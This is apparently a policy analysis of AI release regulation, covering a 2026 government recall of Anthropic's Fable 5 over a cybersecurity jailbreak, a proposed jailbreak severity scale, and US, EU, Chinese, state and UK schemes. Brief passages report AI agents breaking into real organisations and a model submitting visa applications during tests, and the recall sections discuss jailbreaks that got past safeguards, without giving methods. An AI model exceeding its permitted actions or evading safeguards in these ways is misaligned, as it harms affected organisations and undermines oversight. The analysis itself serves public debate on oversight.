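Anthropic complied with the order but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Sacks had described a narrower demand, that the company fix one reported problem or withdraw the model until it was fixed. But if officials made the same demand after every report, a developer could rarely keep a model online for long.

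*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 techniques already known to 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, worked on Fable 5 on launch day. The figure was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the shutdown interrupted the tests. Even so, Fable 5 resisted far more of these techniques than its predecessors, which stayed online when the government withdrew Fable 5.

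A workable standard would have to allow some jailbreaks and forbid others. Anthropic's own standard was that jailbreaks should be either narrow or very hard to find, with monitoring to catch the rest. The government had not agreed to it. The two sides had no common rule for deciding when a jailbreak justified a recall, and more testing before June 9 would not have produced one.

### The settlement

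On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic says the answers the filter doesn't block may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because a filter that fails even 1% of the time won't stop someone who keeps trying.

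The new filter also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that defenders do this work every day and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She had been too pessimistic about Anthropic's ability to block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would disrupt harmless work. She also expected other American developers to make their filters more sensitive to avoid similar treatment.

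Anthropic's own evidence makes it doubtful that the fix improves security. Fable's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and reproduce the same exploit. The new filter therefore makes attacks harder only if Amazon's technique could also have made Fable do something that Opus 4.8 can't.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards on the model it had forced offline. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

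As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The partners can test both the model and its safeguards alongside Anthropic's technical staff before a broad release. Anthropic will also report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continue nearly two years of joint testing, and others build on an executive order the president signed on June 2.

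The settlement does not show who was right about the jailbreak. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and an open conflict with the administration could have interfered with the sale. The government got a fix and earlier access to new models without having to publish its evidence.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft has four criteria:

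| Criterion | Question | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | The same technique works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
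| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring normally stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to find it is.

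Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a jailbreak can become less serious without any change to the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

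By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero, since weaker models could do the same work. An official who suspected the technique could uncover harder flaws would score it higher. The scale makes this disagreement precise, but to settle it someone still has to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on harder problems and compare the results with other models.

CNAS recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process to do this. It proposed four slightly different criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it still works in long tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain the method. The government's response would depend on the result, ranging from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. People who did not build the model would then make the judgement, which Anthropic's scale does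 not ensure by itself.

In November 2026, five months after the recall, the industry was still discussing proposals for rating jailbreaks. That month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

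Anthropic has also opened a channel for anyone to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it unusually transparent because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies. However, Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

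Someone has to check jailbreak claims, as two unconfirmed reports about Fable 5 show. Before the order, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted what he described as a bypass of the model. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that others contained only public information. Days after the model returned, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported, citing online rumours, that another researcher claimed to have broken it. No public confirmation has followed.

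### A recall compared with a gate

The shutdown is the best available evidence that a government can act quickly after a release. Anthropic disabled Fable less than five hours after it received the order and about a day after Amazon's warning. For a hosted model, this speed weakens the premise that action after release comes too late, at least for harms that build up slowly.

A recall is much less effective against the fastest harms. Fable was available for more than three days, and breaking into a computer system can take only a few hours. If attackers had found a universal jailbreak on launch day and kept it secret, they could have used it to break into many systems before the shutdown.

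Mistaken recalls also do harm. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the order prevented almost no harm and took away a product that the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Unlike a mistaken delay before release, a mistaken recall interrupts work that already depends on the model. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. French politicians cited the shutdown as a reason not to depend on American AI. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders whom Anthropic had chosen to receive it first.

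The recall soon began to work like a requirement for approval before release. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release, and another person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". After seeing a rival lose its best product in one evening, a developer has good reason to ask for approval first, even if no law requires it.

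In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who also criticised the order, called on Congress to create such a process for testing and approving frontier models.

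## Which laws and government schemes can stop a release

Anthropic and Senator Warner both asked in June 2026 for a legal process for blocking unsafe models because the United States did not have one. American and British developers still don't need anyone's permission to release a frontier model. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model but does not approve models beforehand. China requires companies to register before launch, mainly to control political content. Most of the measures other governments have adopted since 2023 require or invite developers to test their models, describe the results and report accidents, but let the developers decide whether to release.

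### Promises and reports in 2023

Two weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack each model before release, to publish its abilities and limits, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to tell each other and the government about attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments carried no penalties, and no official could block a model's release if a company broke them.

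In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to tell the government about their training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the white paper's example threshold, and to models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³.

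The order set no minimum test result for release, so a developer could report a terrible result and release the model the next day, although officials would at least have known about it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

### California's attempt to ban dangerous releases

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prohibit developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause, or materially help someone to cause, a "critical harm". Examples of such harm were mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required a developer to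 write a safety plan, guard against theft and be able to shut the model down before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help cause a critical harm.

The developer would have judged the risk itself, without an official examining the model first, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the judgement looked wrong. A court could have ordered the developer to stop. It could also have imposed a fine, but only if the violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $20 million.

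Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of AI systems' abilities and how those were changing.

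Newsom's complaint about size is a reason to cover more models rather than to exempt the largest ones. His complaint about settings makes sense for models used in hospitals or banks, but not for a model used by someone trying to make a weapon at home. His complaint about evidence was stronger, because in 2024 nobody had a reliable way to tell a reasonable risk of catastrophe from an unreasonable one. He did not argue that safeguards worked, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster before acting.

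### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release.

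The developer must then evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. They also apply to open-weight models, which the Act exempts from some lighter duties.

Developers can use a Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and proceed only if the result is acceptable. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market. After release, it has two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm.

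Under the Code, the developer itself decides whether to release a model. The AI Office may receive the report on launch day, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. But the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. If it has serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

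The Act's wording might allow the Commission to restrict a model before launch, for example if the developer's notification gave it cause for concern. Even then, the Commission would have to find a reason to intervene, whereas under a licence the developer would have to justify the release.

### China's registration before launch

China requires official review before some releases. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard includes a safeguard test, in which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

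A model that barely passed would answer one forbidden question in 20 without any jailbreak, which is far too many if the questions are about pathogens. The standard was designed mostly around unlawful content, such as attacks on the political system. A high refusal rate on direct questions is also weak evidence of how a model would respond to a determined attacker. The measures regulate services within China, so they do not clearly prevent a company from publishing weights for people elsewhere to download.

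### State laws built on disclosure

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them.

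Nobody has to approve the framework or the report, and the developer chooses how demanding its framework is. But a large developer must follow the framework it writes. If it promises not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and then releases one that does, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If it had promised only to "consider" such a result, a violation would be much harder to show.

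Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition covers catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model; and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that has not hurt anyone does not count, so this rule would not have required Anthropic to report the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5, even if it had been as serious as the government feared.

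The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register.

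Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can catch a developer that misreports its testing, which neither of the other laws reliably does. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and 2028 is far off given how quickly AI develops.

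### Voluntary tests in Washington

The federal government has been less consistent. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order hours before it was due to take place. Under the order, developers would have given the government early access to their most capable models. The Washington Times (2026) described this as prescreening, though the draft called it voluntary. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) cites reports that technology executives had objected, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, cites reports that David Sacks had raised concerns.

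The narrower order that he signed on June 2 is called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

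A developer can decline any of this without penalty. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Yet ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline with export controls. The two actions are legally compatible because the order says only that its own section on frontier models creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The same export rules could probably stop a launch too, since a ban on access by foreign nationals would have much the same effect the day before release as it did three days after. The United States can therefore block a model, but it does so under a law written for other purposes, with no published standard for what counts as a dangerous model.

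The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to measure models' offensive abilities before release. The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the details of hacking tests secret, but outsiders also cannot tell how capable a model must be for the framework to cover it, or whether it would have covered Fable 5.

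More voluntary measures came after AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. On September 29 Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia) signed a non-binding accord on superintelligence. It had no firm deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that they promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to publish, also by December 2026, how they will stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Independent committees of their boards are to meet by the end of January. The accord specifies no consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

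In October the administration's AI task force also told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The instruction applies after something goes wrong and does not affect a developer's right to release a model.

The table compares the main schemes.

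| Scheme | Applies to | Due before or at release | Can officials block a release first? | Due afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies' most powerful new models | Internal and external red-teaming; public report | No | Sharing information on risks | None |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023–2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Reports on training, security and red-teaming | No | Continued reporting | Those of the Defense Production Act |
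| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan and risk assessment; no release at unreasonable risk | Only through a court | Audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction; a report under the Code | No approval needed, but the Commission may intervene | Incident reports; possible restriction or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
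| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Yes | Correction of unlawful content | Warnings, suspension of the service |
| California SB 53, from 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework and report on the model | No | Incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
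| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | No | Incident reports, within 72 hours in New York; audits in Illinois from 2028 | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| US order of June 2, 2026 | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Optional government access for up to 30 days | Not under this order | Nothing for the developer | None |

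A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to about $900 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. It might lose more than $1 million by delaying a popular model for an hour. The California law therefore depends mainly on developers' concern for their reputations, and on the lawsuits or further laws that an embarrassing disclosure might provoke.

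### How much the weakness of safeguards mattered

Some of these rules do rest on the 2023 argument about safeguards. Executive Order 14110 counted models as potentially dangerous "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against dangerous uses. The drafters evidently did not trust refusals or filters enough to exempt models that had them. The EU AI Act lists the possibility of removing a model's guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk. Its Code of Practice calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and the requirement can vary with how the developer releases the model.

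SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider what people might do by modifying a model after its release. This requirement was a direct response to the fine-tuning problem. Developers of open-weight models opposed the bill partly because of it, since they could not control the modifications.

In these laws, however, weak safeguards mostly affect which models are covered or what a developer has to test, and do not lead to a requirement for permission. Coverage usually depends on the amount of computation used in training, which is a proxy for a model's abilities and does not measure its safeguards. The US order of June 2026 relies on capability more directly. It would cover a model that could hack well enough whether the model had excellent filters or none, but would not cover one that was dangerous in biology and useless at hacking.

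SB 53 is based more on the need for information. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, that the law is meant to ease an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law makes companies disclose how they manage risks so that governments can check their claims and write better rules later. This gives governments access to knowledge that only developers have, which in Shavell's theory is the developers' advantage over a regulator.

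By late 2026 lawmakers were responding to a different kind of failure. Newsom convened a new expert panel after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies. The federal task force issued its October instruction after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Several of the best-known incidents happened during developers' own tests, so they strengthen the case for government oversight, but not specifically for a government check at the point of release.

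### Why most governments chose disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that governments did not know what to require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule written in 2023 might have required a particular kind of refusal training and ignored the filters that now provide much of the protection. A duty to publish a framework lets developers adopt a better method without waiting for a new law.

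Disclosure also does less harm when lawmakers are wrong. Requiring a report on a harmless model takes up some of the developer's staff time, while blocking the model deprives customers of all its benefits. Mistakes about acceptable models were the gate's main weakness in the earlier invented calculation, where they made up most of the total loss.

Politics mattered at least as much. Newsom refused to sign a release ban in 2024, and Hochul refused to keep one in 2025. Trump delayed signing even a voluntary early-access plan, reportedly after Sacks and technology executives objected, and then signed a narrower one. Congress could also override state laws. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, published around the time of the June order, that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. Opponents have less reason to seek such a block if a state's law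 is modest.

These explanations don't show that disclosure is enough. A law that gathers evidence is useful only if the evidence arrives before an irreversible mistake and someone acts on it. Under SB 53, a developer could honestly report a serious weakness in an open-weight model and release the model with that weakness on the same day, after which nobody could recall it.

Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the last step. They point out that many governments will want to know that a model has had proper safety tests before they allow its release. On that view, disclosure requirements could develop into approval requirements, as they did in US drug law over half a century. Several people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well, but some now work for companies that the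 law regulates.

### New proposals for a power to stop models

Newsom has moved towards stronger powers. In September 2026 he rejected another tougher bill but told state agencies to develop new safety plans. The expert panel's recommendations came out on November 18. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that state officials would be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Independent auditors would also have to test models.

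These are proposals, and the shutdown power would apply after something had gone wrong. But the testing requirement would apply throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A law that made passing the test a condition of release would let California stop a release, while one that only required developers to take the test and publish the result would be a stricter version of SB 53. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

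Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have written to the Trump administration to ask for mandatory federal standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Their letter shows support in both parties, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

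The power over training would apply earlier than a release gate, so it could address accidents like those that have happened during tests. But officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, using forecasts based on its size and predecessors, and developers themselves have got such forecasts wrong. The waiting period depends less on forecasts, because the stronger model already exists and people can use the time to study it.

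Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an established company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in doing that, and even an honest proposal can have that effect. But rules that apply only to the most advanced laboratories would affect Anthropic first, and it had already lost its best product to a government order in June. Sacks would have a strong case if a small company had to pay for evaluators and assessments before it had a model anywhere near the frontier.

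Sacks reportedly objected to prescreening in May and defended the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. Both positions are consistent with the view that the government should intervene when someone finds a specific danger and otherwise let companies release what they like. But the Fable order gave Anthropic no published standard to meet, and a company can find unpredictable intervention as burdensome as a licence.

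### Britain's refusal to make testing compulsory

The UK's AI Security Institute is respected for its testing, but it has no legal power to stop a release if it thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to new models. The committee wants laws to fill ten gaps, including that there is no right to examine models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It treats "irreversible release", such as the publication of weights, as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards.

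Ministers had seemed open to legislation. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked about compulsory testing before deployment, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government would bring forward an AI law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another minister, Narayan, later said the government would consider requiring tests if existing arrangements failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*

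On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. He was mainly concerned that developers might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) adds that officials also fear a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for pre-release testing to become normal.

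Reynolds's concern is reasonable for a country that hosts few frontier developers. If a company chose not to release a model in Britain, British hospitals and businesses would go without it, while attackers abroad could still use it against them. British pre-release rules would also have no effect on weights published in another country.

But the voluntary arrangement is fragile too. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. The administration withdrew the request in October. Britain had passed no AI law that could have provoked the request, so avoiding regulation did not secure its access to the models.

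The EU's experience also suggests that developers will accept some legal duties to keep a large market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its Code of Practice, although Meta refused. Britain's market is much smaller, and a power to refuse releases would burden developers more than the Code does. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers would find it harder to stay away from several countries that shared a rule, and the committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international convention on AI safety.
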